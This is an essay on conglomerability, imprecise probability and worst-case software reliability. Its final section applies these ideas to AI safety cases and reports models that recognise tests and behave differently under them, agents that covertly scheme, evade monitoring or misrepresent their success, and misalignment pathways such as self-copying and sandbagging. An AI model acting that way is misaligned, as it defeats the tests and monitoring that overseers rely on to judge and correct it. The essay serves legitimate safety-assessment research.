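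2. Suppose instead that disintegrability fails for some event A. With finite additivity, an infinite sum can fall short of the whole but can't exceed it, so P(A) is greater than the sum of the P(A and B). The probability of "not A" is at least the corresponding sum. Adding the two shows that the probabilities of the cells add up to less than 1.
3. Call the shortfall s. Give the first cell an extra s/2, the second an extra s/4, the third an extra s/8 and so on. The new values add up to 1, and each is higher than before.
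4. To turn these values into a probability Q on all events, choose one possibility in each cell and give it the whole of that cell's new value. This Q is countably additive and beats P on every cell.

For Dubins's belief the shortfall is 1/2, and step 3 gives the numbers exactly the probabilities they have under lottery E.

The proof makes the principle easier to judge. For a single partition, the principle is stronger than conglomerability, since the mixture of red and blue tickets is conglomerable but not disintegrable in the strict form. Anyone who already tolerates failures of conglomerability has little reason to accept a stronger principle.

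Stewart and Nielsen also doubt that the principle settles which partitions conglomerability should be required in. Requiring the principle in all partitions excludes exactly the probabilities that are not countably additive, as does requiring conglomerability in all countable partitions. Since the two requirements exclude the same beliefs, they should face the same objections, including the charge of arbitrariness.

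This second point seems weaker to the extent that Easwaran's principle has independent appeal. The principle doesn't mention a limit on the size of the partition; the limit follows from a fact about adding positive numbers. Someone who finds the principle compelling for that reason has a reason to stop at that limit, even if a different principle would have set the same one. But someone who believes in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers will expect some other probability function to give every number a higher probability than theirs does, and may see nothing wrong with that. Stewart and Nielsen remain ambivalent about the principle.

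### Two independent draws

Another argument against the requirement concerns independence. Suppose you have separate beliefs about two quantities, and you judge that learning about one would not change your belief about the other. You want the most cautious joint belief that respects both your separate beliefs and this judgement. Such a belief always exists when both quantities have finitely many possible values. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* proves that in Williams's theory it also exists when they have infinitely many. Miranda and Zaffalon found in 2015 that in that case it may not exist under Walley's theory.

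Suppose two numbers are drawn fairly from all the whole numbers, and let A be the event that the first is at most the second. Whatever the first number is, the second is still a fair draw and exceeds it with probability 1, so A has probability 1 given the first number. By the same reasoning, A has probability 0 given the second number. Conglomerability therefore requires P(A) to be 1 for the test that reveals the first number and 0 for the test that reveals the second. No joint belief can satisfy both, which is the same conflict as with Lévy's pairs.

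In Williams's theory a joint belief exists, but its lower and upper probabilities for A are 0 and 1, even though the belief about each draw was precise. How informative the joint belief is also depends on how broad the judgement of independence is. An example is the event that the first number is odd and the second even, when each number has probability 1/2 of being odd and 1/2 of being even. If you judge only that learning the exact value of one number is irrelevant to the other, the lower probability of this event is 0, because each exact value has probability zero and the judgement therefore puts almost no constraint on the joint belief. If you judge that learning any fact about one number is irrelevant to the other, including that it is odd, the lower probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The paper recommends the broader judgement for this reason.

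A supporter of conglomerability could blame the conflict over A on the fair draws, since multiplying the probabilities of two countably additive lotteries over the whole numbers gives a joint belief that is conglomerable in both partitions. But Walley's theory allows some lotteries that give each number probability zero. One that gives every set probability 0 or 1 satisfies his condition in every partition, yet two independent draws from it produce the same conflict. His theory allows each of these beliefs separately but has no way to combine them with a judgement of independence.

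## A long run of passed tests

A pass-or-fail test has two possible outcomes. If you repeat the test until the first failure, there are infinitely many, because the failure may come on any test or never. For a single probability, conglomerability always holds if you fix the number of tests in advance, but it may not hold if the number is unlimited.

### A certain failure with no date

In his 1933 book, Kolmogorov remarked that an event of probability zero may occur in a long enough series of trials. Countable additivity rules this out, but *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* shows that the remark is consistent with finite additivity. The paper describes a belief under which a system passes each particular test with probability 1, yet is certain to fail some test.

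The rival lottery from Dubins's example can produce such a belief. Suppose the system fails exactly one test, and the rival lottery draws the number of that test. The probability that this number is among the first 10,000 is zero, as it is for any other limit. For any fixed number of tests, the results are independent, and you make the same predictions as someone who is certain that the system never fails. However many tests the system has passed, you remain certain that it will pass the next one and that it will eventually fail.

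To see what this does to conglomerability, let a fair coin decide whether lottery E or the rival draws the number of the failed test. After n passed tests, the probability that the coin selected E is

(1/2 × 2^−n) / (1/2 × 2^−n + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

The probability of E is about 0.001 after ten passes, and it keeps falling with each further pass. But, as in Dubins's example, the first failure raises it to 1, no matter when it occurs. You are certain that a test will eventually fail, so if you plan to test until one does, you know that you will end up certain of E, although its probability is only 1/2 now.

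The problem disappears if you plan to stop after ten tests. The run then has eleven possible outcomes: a failure on one of the ten tests, or ten passes. The outcomes with a failure have a total probability just under 1/2, and each makes E certain. Ten passes make E very improbable. The weighted average is exactly 1/2. The records form nested partitions as the run continues, but each partition is finite.

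### A defect that no finite record reveals

A belief can have this defect without showing it in its predictions about finitely many tests. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, construct a belief with two parts. In the first part, which has weight α, the system fails a single test, and a version of the rival lottery picks which one. The second part, which has the remaining weight, is a countably additive belief in which the first failure comes on test k with probability 2^−k. They also define a companion belief, which replaces the first part with certainty that the system never fails. The companion is countably additive and agrees with the original belief on every event that a finite number of tests can settle.

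With α = 1/2, both beliefs give the first part a probability of 1/(1 + 2^−10), or about 0.999, after ten passes. Someone with the companion belief is then 99.9% sure that the system will never fail, while someone with the original belief is certain that it will. But both would accept the same bets on any finite number of further tests, so no finite record can favour one belief over the other.

By the 1984 theorem on the extent of non-conglomerability, the original belief has gaps as close to 1/2 as we like in suitable countable partitions, while the companion has none. This difference does not matter for a safety claim about a fixed number of future uses, because the claim has the same probability under both beliefs. It does matter for claims with no time limit, such as "this system will never fail".

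Khan and colleagues built their example to refute a 2021 theorem of Nielsen's about when people can expect their probabilities to converge to the truth. Under the original belief, the probability of any event almost surely approaches 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. Other merely finitely additive beliefs satisfy a stronger condition: the probabilities converge at a common rate outside an event of arbitrarily small probability. So someone can expect to learn the truth from a long enough run and still have a belief that is not conglomerable.

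### Ten thousand passes and the next ten thousand

Real runs are finite, and for them the choice of credal set matters more than countable additivity. A common choice is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, explains using tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. For tests, each member of the credal set has two parameters. The first, γ, is its initial probability of failure. The second, λ, is its strength, which controls how slowly it learns. After f failures in n tests, the member's probability that the next test fails is

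(γλ + f) / (λ + n).

Each member of the credal set has the same effect as λ earlier tests, a share γ of which failed. The set contains a member for every γ between 0 and 1, with λ fixed. If λ = 2, the lower probability of failure before any tests is 0 and the upper probability is 1. After 10,000 passes, the lower probability is still 0, but the upper probability, which comes from members with γ close to 1, has fallen to 2/10,002, or about 0.0002.

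What about the next 10,000 tests? For members with γ close to 1, the probability of passing one more test after n passes is close to n/(n + 2). We multiply these probabilities, with n increasing by one after each pass:

(10,000/10,002) × (10,001/10,003) × ... × (19,999/20,001) = (10,000 × 10,001) / (20,000 × 20,001) ≈ 0.25.

All the other factors cancel, so the upper probability of at least one failure is about 0.75. After n passes, the upper probability of a failure in the next m tests is about 1 − (n/(n + m))². A long run of passes supports strong claims about the next test but only weak ones about another run of the same length.

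With no limit on the number of future tests, even the lower probability of a failure is 1. This is because every member gives m further passes a probability of about (n/(n + m))^(2γ), where γ is the member's parameter, and this shrinks to zero as m grows. For any fixed number of future tests, however, the lower probability of a failure is 0. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, find it hard to accept that someone could be certain of an eventual failure before seeing any evidence.

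As with the belief at the start of this section, the lower probability is 0 for a failure within any fixed limit and 1 for a failure at some time. But every member of this credal set is countably additive, so the set satisfies Walley's condition in every partition. Someone can therefore satisfy conglomerability and be certain that a failure will happen, yet assign lower probability 0 to its happening within any fixed limit.

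### The worst prior that the evidence allows

The imprecise Dirichlet model does not allow for a system with no faults. Assessors of safety-critical software, such as a nuclear power plant's protection system, sometimes have reason to think it might be faultless. They may have formal analyses of the code, or a long record of the same software working elsewhere. Such evidence rarely justifies a complete prior distribution for the probability x that the software fails on a random demand. But it may justify a few statements about that distribution, and those statements define a credal set.

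Conservative Bayesian inference conditions every prior in this set on the test results and gives the most pessimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the idea to Bishop and colleagues in 2011. In 2013, Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the worst-case chance that software handles its next demands without failing, given a prior probability that it never fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution that covers this case.

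Suppose you give "never fails" (x = 0) a prior probability of at least 0.9 and don't specify how the rest is distributed. The software then passes 10,000 independent tests. What is the highest probability of failure on the next test that these assumptions allow?

1. Take a prior that gives "never fails" exactly 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on a single value of x. After the passes, its probability of a failure on the next test is 0.1 × x(1 − x)^10,000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^10,000).
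2. Spreading the 0.1 over several values of x cannot give a worse answer. The result would be one average divided by another, which cannot exceed the largest of the separate ratios.
3. Write x = t/10,000, so that (1 − x)^10,000 is very close to e^−t. The probability of failure becomes t e^−t / (9 + e^−t), divided by 10,000.
4. Setting the derivative to zero gives 9(t − 1) = e^−t, so t is about 1.039. The probability of failure is then 0.0393/10,000, or about 3.9 in a million. A prior probability above 0.9 would make it lower still.

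In the worst case, the software might fail about once in 9,600 tests. Software with a higher failure rate would probably have failed a test during the run, and software with a lower rate is less likely to fail the next test.

The following table compares the two models after 10,000 passes.

| Number of further tests | Upper probability of a failure, imprecise Dirichlet model | Worst case with 0.9 on "never fails" |
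|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0000039 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.095 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.1 |

The last entry is the same as before the tests. If the remaining 0.1 is assigned to an extremely small x, the software almost certainly passes all 10,000 tests whether or not it has a fault, so the passes provide almost no evidence that it is faultless. The 0.9 has to come from other evidence, because in the worst case the tests never increase it.

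The worst prior also depends on the question. For a failure in the next 10,000 tests, the worst value of x is about 1 in 13,900, rather than 1 in 9,600. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and record. Similarly, in the three prisoners problem, the lowest probabilities after the guard's two answers came from different assumptions about the guard.

A single failure in the run shows that the software is not faultless, and the assessor's statements allow the remaining 0.1 of probability to lie on values of x close to 1. The worst-case probability of passing the next test is then zero, however many tests the software has passed. To avoid this, the assessor must also state how likely it is that x is small but not zero.

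Even then, the software must be tested on thousands of demands. Salako and Muhammad compare a uniform prior for x with a credal set whose priors need only match its probabilities for three ranges of x. To be about 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands, an assessor must see it handle 4,602 demands without a failure when using the uniform prior, and 46,861 when using the credal set. If the software fails on one demand, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

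### Tests that are not independent

These calculations assume that the tests are independent for a given x. Salako and Zhao list several reasons to doubt this. Inputs that cause failures often come in clusters, an early failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can get steadily harsher during a run. In an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

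Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to a model in which the probability of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. They find that if an assessor is not confident enough in the software beforehand, a long enough run of passes will reduce the assessor's confidence that it is reliable.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the software is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, it fails each test independently with probability 1 in 100,000. If it is bad, its results depend on a condition that stays the same for the whole run, so it either fails every test, with probability 0.1, or passes every test, with probability 0.9.

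| Tests passed, with no failures | Probability of this record if good | Probability of this record if bad | Probability that the software is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99999 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.368 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

The first pass is mild evidence that the software is good. But as the run gets longer, a perfect record becomes steadily less likely for the good software and no less likely for the bad software. One failure among the passes would prove that the software is good, since the bad software never has a mixed record. This fits another result of Salako and Zhao, that in some cases a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with a few.

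Conglomerability holds in this example. A run of 100,000 tests has a probability of about 0.63 of containing no failures, 0.32 of being mixed and 0.05 of containing only failures. The probability that the software is good would be 0.29 after a run with no failures, 1 after a mixed run and 0 after a run of only failures, and the weighted average is 0.5. A run with no failures can lower your confidence in the software because a mixed run would raise it.

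Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence sometimes leads to conservative claims rather than overly optimistic ones, depending on how reliable the software is, how its failures are arranged and what kind of dependence the assessor allows for. They also find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

### Why a set of all priors never learns

In the calculation with 10,000 passes, lowering the prior probability of "never fails" from 0.9 to 0.01 still gives a worst-case probability of failure of only about 2.6 in 10,000. With no minimum on that prior probability, the worst case is 1, because the credal set then includes priors that put all their weight on values of x just below 1. Under these priors, the 10,000 passes were extraordinary luck and the next test is still expected to fail.

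This is called belief inertia. In the most extreme case, the credal set contains every probability on sequences of test results. One member assigns probability 1 to the system passing exactly 10,000 tests and then failing, and another assigns probability 1 to it never failing. After 10,000 passes, the probability of a failure on the next test therefore still ranges from 0 to 1. This set is vacuous, and vacuous beliefs satisfy Walley's condition in every partition, so conglomerability does not prevent inertia either.

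Bradley regards this as the right result for complete ignorance. Under some members of the set, each pass makes the next test more likely to fail, and someone who can't rule those members out has no basis for learning from the past. Inertia is more troubling when each pass lowers the probability of failure under every member. Suppose the set contains all the members of Walley's model for every strength λ. Under a member with γ = 0.99 and λ = 10 million, the probability that the next test fails is still 0.989 after 10,000 passes. That probability would approach zero in a long enough run of passes, but for any run, there are members with a large enough λ that their probability of failure has hardly changed.

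James Joyce, Susanna Rinard and others have proposed excluding extreme priors, those with γ near 0 or 1. Aron Vallinder points out that this does not solve the problem, because members with very large λ will still hardly move from their starting values. If γ may range from 0.1 to 0.9 and λ has no limit, the upper probability of failure stays at or just below 0.9 after any number of passes. Bradley favours limiting λ, which gives the imprecise Dirichlet model again. With a limit of 2, γ can be anything between 0 and 1 and the set still responds to the test results.

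Clinton Castro and Casey Hart object that any such limit is arbitrary. If a credal set should contain every prior that fits the evidence, it should include stubborn priors too. Bradley replies that the limit can express how much risk of error a person accepts in order to learn faster. For example, someone might require the lower probability of passing the next test to be at least 0.9 after 100 passes. This lower probability is 100/(100 + λ) for the largest λ allowed, so λ can be at most about 11. Two assessors with the same evidence can then reasonably disagree about how many tests are enough because they differ in how cautious they are. More passes make this disagreement less important but cannot settle it.

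A different reply changes the updating rule to Alpha Cut, which drops every member of the set whose probability for the evidence is less than α times the highest probability that any member assigns to it. Evidence can then narrow even a vacuous set. But Peden and colleagues show that the narrowing can stop when all the results are the same, as they are in a successful safety demonstration. With α = 0.75, the first pass narrows the interval for the probability of passing from 0–1 to 0.75–1, and 199 further passes leave it unchanged.

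The sticking seems to depend on applying the cut to one result at a time. A member that always gives a pass a probability of 0.75 survives each cut. But it gives 200 passes in a row a probability of 0.75^200, which is practically zero, so a single cut based on the whole record would remove it. The lower probability of passing would then be 0.75^(1/200), or about 0.9986. This avoids the sticking, but the answer then depends on whether the results arrive separately or together.

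The rule can also lead to a sure loss. In another example from Peden and colleagues, someone who has seen three heads and one tail applies the rule to heads and tails separately, and gets lower probabilities of 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails. They will therefore pay 60 cents for a ticket on each side that pays one euro if that side comes up. The two tickets cost 1.20 euros and only one pays out, so they lose 20 cents whichever side comes up. This cannot happen under the generalised Bayes rule, because its lower probabilities for an event and its opposite never add up to more than 1.

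### Hill's rule and conformal prediction

Test records often contain measurements as well as passes and failures. Suppose each of 10,000 tests of a pump recorded the pump's peak temperature. The statistician Bruce Hill proposed treating the next value as equally likely to fall into each of the n + 1 gaps created by n earlier values, counting the regions below the lowest and above the highest. The probability that the next test is hotter than all the earlier ones is then 1/10,001. This rule requires no prior or model of how temperatures vary.

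In 1939, Harold Jeffreys had already proposed the rule for two earlier observations, with a probability of 1/3 for each gap, and R. A. Fisher objected that this was not a genuine degree of belief. Nobody disputes that, before you see any temperatures, each of 10,001 tests has the same chance of being the hottest if their order is irrelevant (statisticians then call them exchangeable) and there are no ties. Hill's rule gives the last test that same chance even after you have seen the first 10,000 temperatures, whatever they are.

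Conformal prediction relies on the undisputed fact that the hundredth temperature is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. To predict this temperature after 99 tests, you consider each candidate value and count how many of the 100 values, including the candidate, are at least as high. You keep the candidate if this count is more than 5, which leaves all values up to the fifth-highest earlier temperature. The hundredth temperature lies in this range with probability 95%.

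As *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* points out, the boundaries of such ranges are always earlier observations, so the method divides the line into the same gaps as Hill's rule. But conformal prediction guarantees only that the whole procedure succeeds 95% of the time. It doesn't give the probability of each gap once you know the 99 temperatures. Anyone who reads it as giving each gap a probability of 1/100 is also assuming Hill's rule.

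The paper reports a theorem of David Lane and William Sudderth that any exchangeable belief fails conglomerability if it follows Hill's rule for every number of observations. We can see why from the simplest case, with one earlier observation, Y1, and a new one, Y2. Under the rule, Y2 is equally likely to be below or above Y1, whatever Y1 turns out to be.

1. Choose any number c, and consider the event that Y1 is at most c and Y2 is below Y1. By the rule, averaged over the values of Y1 up to c, this event has half the probability of "Y1 is at most c".
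2. In this event, both observations are at most c and the second is the smaller one. By exchangeability, the event also has half the probability of "both are at most c".
3. So "Y1 is at most c" and "both are at most c" have the same probability. The probability that Y1 is at most c while Y2 is above c is therefore zero, for every c.
4. Whenever Y1 is below Y2, some fraction lies between them. There are only countably many fractions, and by step 3 each has probability zero of being at least Y1 and below Y2. Under countable additivity, Y1 would therefore be below Y2 with probability zero. But the rule says 1/2.

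Conglomerability for gambles requires the average in step 1 when a test reveals Y1. A belief that follows the rule but violates this average therefore fails conglomerability for that test. If it satisfies the average, it cannot be countably additive, by step 4, so by the 1984 theorem it fails conglomerability in some countable partition. Hill showed that some beliefs follow the rule for every number of observations, but they all fail conglomerability in one of these two ways.

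None of this affects the 95% guarantee, which concerns one prediction at a time. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* recommends using conformal prediction as a final check on a system's outputs, and a countably additive model for any beliefs that someone will later update or combine. The guarantee also assumes that the next case comes from the same mixture of cases as the earlier ones. If a model's errors grow with the load on the pump, an error margin calibrated mostly on light loads will be too narrow when heavy loads become common, even though the relation between load and error has not changed. Calibrating each class of situation separately can reduce this problem, but it leaves fewer tests for each class.

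## A safety argument that divides an AI system's situations into classes

Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it may meet. Assessors therefore often sort the situations into classes and deal with each class separately. For a system that answers requests, one class might be requests for computer code and another requests for medical advice. The argument has three steps:

1. Every situation that the system may meet belongs to one of the classes.
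2. In each class, the upper probability of harm is at most c.
3. Therefore the upper probability of harm is at most c overall.

Such an argument can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### From every class to the whole

Let H be the event that the system causes harm. Step 3 relies on the inequality

U(H) ≤ the highest value of U(H | B),

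where B runs through the classes. This is conglomerability for upper probabilities, and it is one half of the span condition. With finitely many classes it always holds, however many there are, because each member's overall probability is an average over the classes. The assessors don't need to know how often each class will come up, so the bound survives any change in the mix of situations.

With infinitely many classes, the step needs Walley's condition. Under Dubins's belief, for example, if the rival lottery stood for harm, the probability of harm would be 0 given any one class but 1/2 overall.

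No published work seems to apply conglomerability to AI safety directly, so the connection made here between the theorems and AI safety cases is an inference.

The argument is still valid under dilation. When a test dilates H, the upper probability of harm is higher in every class than it is overall, so the bound in step 3 is true but higher than necessary.

### A trillion classes

A finite argument still needs a bound for every class, and the number of classes grows quickly with the number of features used to define them. Forty yes-or-no features define about 1.1 trillion classes. At a thousand tests a second, testing each of a trillion classes once would take about 32 years. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists this combinatorial explosion among the main technical obstacles to testing AI systems.

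Assessors therefore test some of the classes. The following constructed example, a finite version of Dubins's two lotteries, shows how little that may tell them. A system is about to receive a request from one of a trillion classes. With probability 1/2 the request comes from an ordinary user, who does no harm and whose request falls in class n with probability 2^−n. Otherwise it comes from an attacker, who picks one of the trillion classes at random and always uses the answer to do harm. The two prior probabilities of 1/2 cancel, so

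P(harm | n) = 10^−12 / (10^−12 + 2^−n).

| Class | Probability of this class, ordinary user | Probability of this class, attacker | Probability of harm, given this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000000001 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.001 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 0.52 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,100 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 0.999 |

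Suppose the assessors study the first 30 classes and correctly conclude that the probability of harm is at most about 0.001 in each. Those classes contain all but about a billionth of ordinary users' requests. Yet the overall probability of harm is 1/2, because the attacker's request has only 30 chances in a trillion of falling in one of them.

Conglomerability holds here, since 1/2 lies between the lowest and highest values for the classes. The mistake would be in step 2, because the bound of 0.001 fails in nearly every class that nobody studied. To see what the 30 bounds do support, let T be the event that the situation belongs to a tested class. Every member P of the credal set satisfies

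P(H) ≤ c × P(T) + P(not T),

so U(H) is at most c + U(not T). In the example this gives about 0.501, almost all of it from the untested classes. Tests within a class show how the system behaves there, but they don't show how likely it is to meet a situation from some other class.

How the assessors choose which classes to test also matters. If they had picked a single class at random from the trillion, it would almost certainly have been one where harm has a probability above 0.999. But random choice would fail if all the harm came from a handful of classes. Choosing classes by frequency of use, choosing them at random and deliberately searching for harmful ones each miss something that another method might find.

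The bounds for the early classes are also sensitive to small changes in the belief. If we replace 1% of the belief with complete ignorance, as in the earlier repair of Dubins's belief, the upper probability of harm in class 10 rises from one in a billion to 0.95, while the overall upper probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.505.

### How published safety cases divide the risk

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The safety case's top claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above ten million dollars.

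The draft divides this allowance as follows:

| Source of harm | Allowance | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

Scheming here means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's.

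Unlike the bound c, each allowance limits the probability that harm occurs *and* comes from a given source, so the assessors add the allowances instead of taking the largest. In the trillion-class example, the probability that harm occurs and the request is in class n is 1 in 2 trillion for every n, and these probabilities add up to 1/2. Under Dubins's belief, they are all zero, yet the total probability of harm is still 1/2. Adding infinitely many allowances therefore requires countable additivity, but RobotCorp has only a few.

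Barrett and colleagues require that every harm scenario go to exactly one branch, so that the allowances can be added, and they note that nobody has yet tried this rule on scenarios with several causes. For an upper bound, it would be enough to assign each scenario to at least one branch, because counting a scenario twice makes the total too high, which is safe. The danger is that no branch counts a scenario. This could happen if the people who analyse mistakes assume that a mixed scenario belongs under scheming, and the people who analyse scheming assume that it belongs under mistakes.

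The draft's arithmetic is also incomplete. It splits scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through the company's other systems. The first has a limit of 1 in 40,000, which uses up the whole allowance for scheming, and the second has no number yet. Barrett and colleagues describe the case as unfinished. It is meant to help RobotCorp decide whether to pay for more work, and most of the evidence is still to come.

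The draft's argument about harm through the robots' software relies on three supports: tests meant to show that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, checks on the code before anyone uses it, and physical limits on the robot that no software can override. Barrett and colleagues expect to remove the tests from the argument, partly because an agent might recognise them. A physical limit doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the situation, so it can cover classes that nobody listed.

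Suppose, for example, that the upper probability of harm is 1 in 20,000 in every tested class, and that the system has at most a 1% chance of encountering a situation from an untested class. Without a further safeguard, the bound on the overall probability of harm is slightly above 1%, which is far too high for RobotCorp. If physical limits keep the probability of harm in untested situations below 1 in 200, those situations add at most 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 20,000, and the overall bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

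Real developers divide the risk in a similar way, though usually without numbers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argues that its models are weak at deception on complex tasks and lack consistent dangerous goals, then examines specific pathways to catastrophe. The evidence is more reassuring about long, complicated schemes than about single harmful actions. Anthropic also cautions that its tests may not have revealed everything the models can do.

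The company's August 2026 Risk Report has a more formal model, which a blog post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains. The model splits the expected harm from misaligned AI into three parts:

- harm that arises without anyone intending it, through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or putting less than full effort into safety research;
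- harm that arises in the same way, but through a pathway that is not on the list;
- harm from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered.

Tests and monitoring bear mainly on the eight listed pathways. The argument from them depends on the central claim that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight secretly, because the absence of observed misconduct is strong evidence only if that claim holds. The post's author finds the argument about unlisted pathways unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of every pathway. This part of the argument plays the same role as U(not T) in the trillion-class example. Anthropic's model also distinguishes misalignment that appears everywhere from misalignment that appears only on particular inputs. Its arguments about the second kind are weaker because rare behaviour is harder to observe.

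Sometimes judgement has to replace tests even for a risk that is on the list. Anthropic's February 2026 report drew a conclusion about AI automating research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because most of the tests had become too easy to be informative.

Tests of ability may also be unable to supply the upper bound on harm that the safety argument needs in step 2, because they give only a lower bound on ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that passing a test proves a system has an ability, but a system that fails may still have it. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting tools, it exploited 71%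 on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), like the class-by-class argument, starts from the impossibility of exhaustive testing. OpenAI combines three sources of evidence. Fixed sets of tests cover known kinds of failure, such as bypassing restrictions or hiding obstacles from users. Observation during training and use covers a wider range of situations but can miss rare failures. AI agents with a large computing budget search for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing the task after each attempt.

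In the terms used here, the searching agents look for the class with the highest probability of harm, and step 3 requires that probability. If they find a class whose probability of harm exceeds a proposed bound, the bound is too low. Failing to find one supports the bound only to the extent that the search would have found such a class if it existed.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

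Even in a tested class, the tests measure how the system behaves under test, but step 2 needs a bound on how it behaves in use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call the assumption that fills this gap "situation-generalization": observed behaviour carries over, with enough confidence, to the relevant real situations. Without this assumption, each class consists of two cells, "in a test" and "in use", and the tests provide evidence about only the first. Conglomerability cannot supply a bound for the second cell, which nobody has observed, because it only combines bounds that assessors already have.

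The assumption is doubtful because current models often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, describes evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry. It also explains why recognising a test could make a model seem either safer or less safe than it is. The model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

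Recent measurements show errors in both directions. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar real tasks. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being under test in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 23% of real ones, although the test cases only approximately matched the real tasks.

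The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the agents that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

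*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, gives contrary evidence. Three openly available models each behaved unsafely less often in runs where they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. These are correlations, and suspicion was fairly rare, but if a similar pattern held elsewhere, tests would underestimate how often models behave unsafely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers directly changed models' awareness of tests. The effect on safety varied in size and direction from model to model.

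OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. Such a test can still help a developer choose between two models, but ranking models correctly is not enough for a safety case, because its bound is an absolute number.

An investigation of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings gives a sense of how far off that number could be. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed.

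Suppose a model recognises 43% of the tests in some class as tests, and never mistakes a real situation for a test. If recognition is independent of how dangerous the situation is, the worst case is that the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. All the observed harm then comes from the other 57% of tests, so the rate of harm in use is 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the observed rate. Without the independence assumption, the recognised tests could be exactly the ones in which the model would otherwise have done harm. The model could then do no harm in testing and still do harm in 43% of real situations. The bound therefore depends much less on the number of tests than on what the assessors can justify assuming about recognition.

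The share of tests that a model recognises as tests is uncertain. Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

One response is to restrict safety claims when a model is known to behave differently in tests and in use, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a framework for doing this. Another is to collect evidence from use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. Such figures avoid the gap between testing and use, but only for common situations. A kind of situation that arises once in 100,000 sessions would have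 about a 92% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

### A bound for each situation as it arises

Developers could also wait until a situation occurs and bound the risk then. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guard that estimates the risk of each action an AI system proposes and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It is unknown which candidate theory of the world is correct, so the guard uses a cautious theory that is still plausible given the data.

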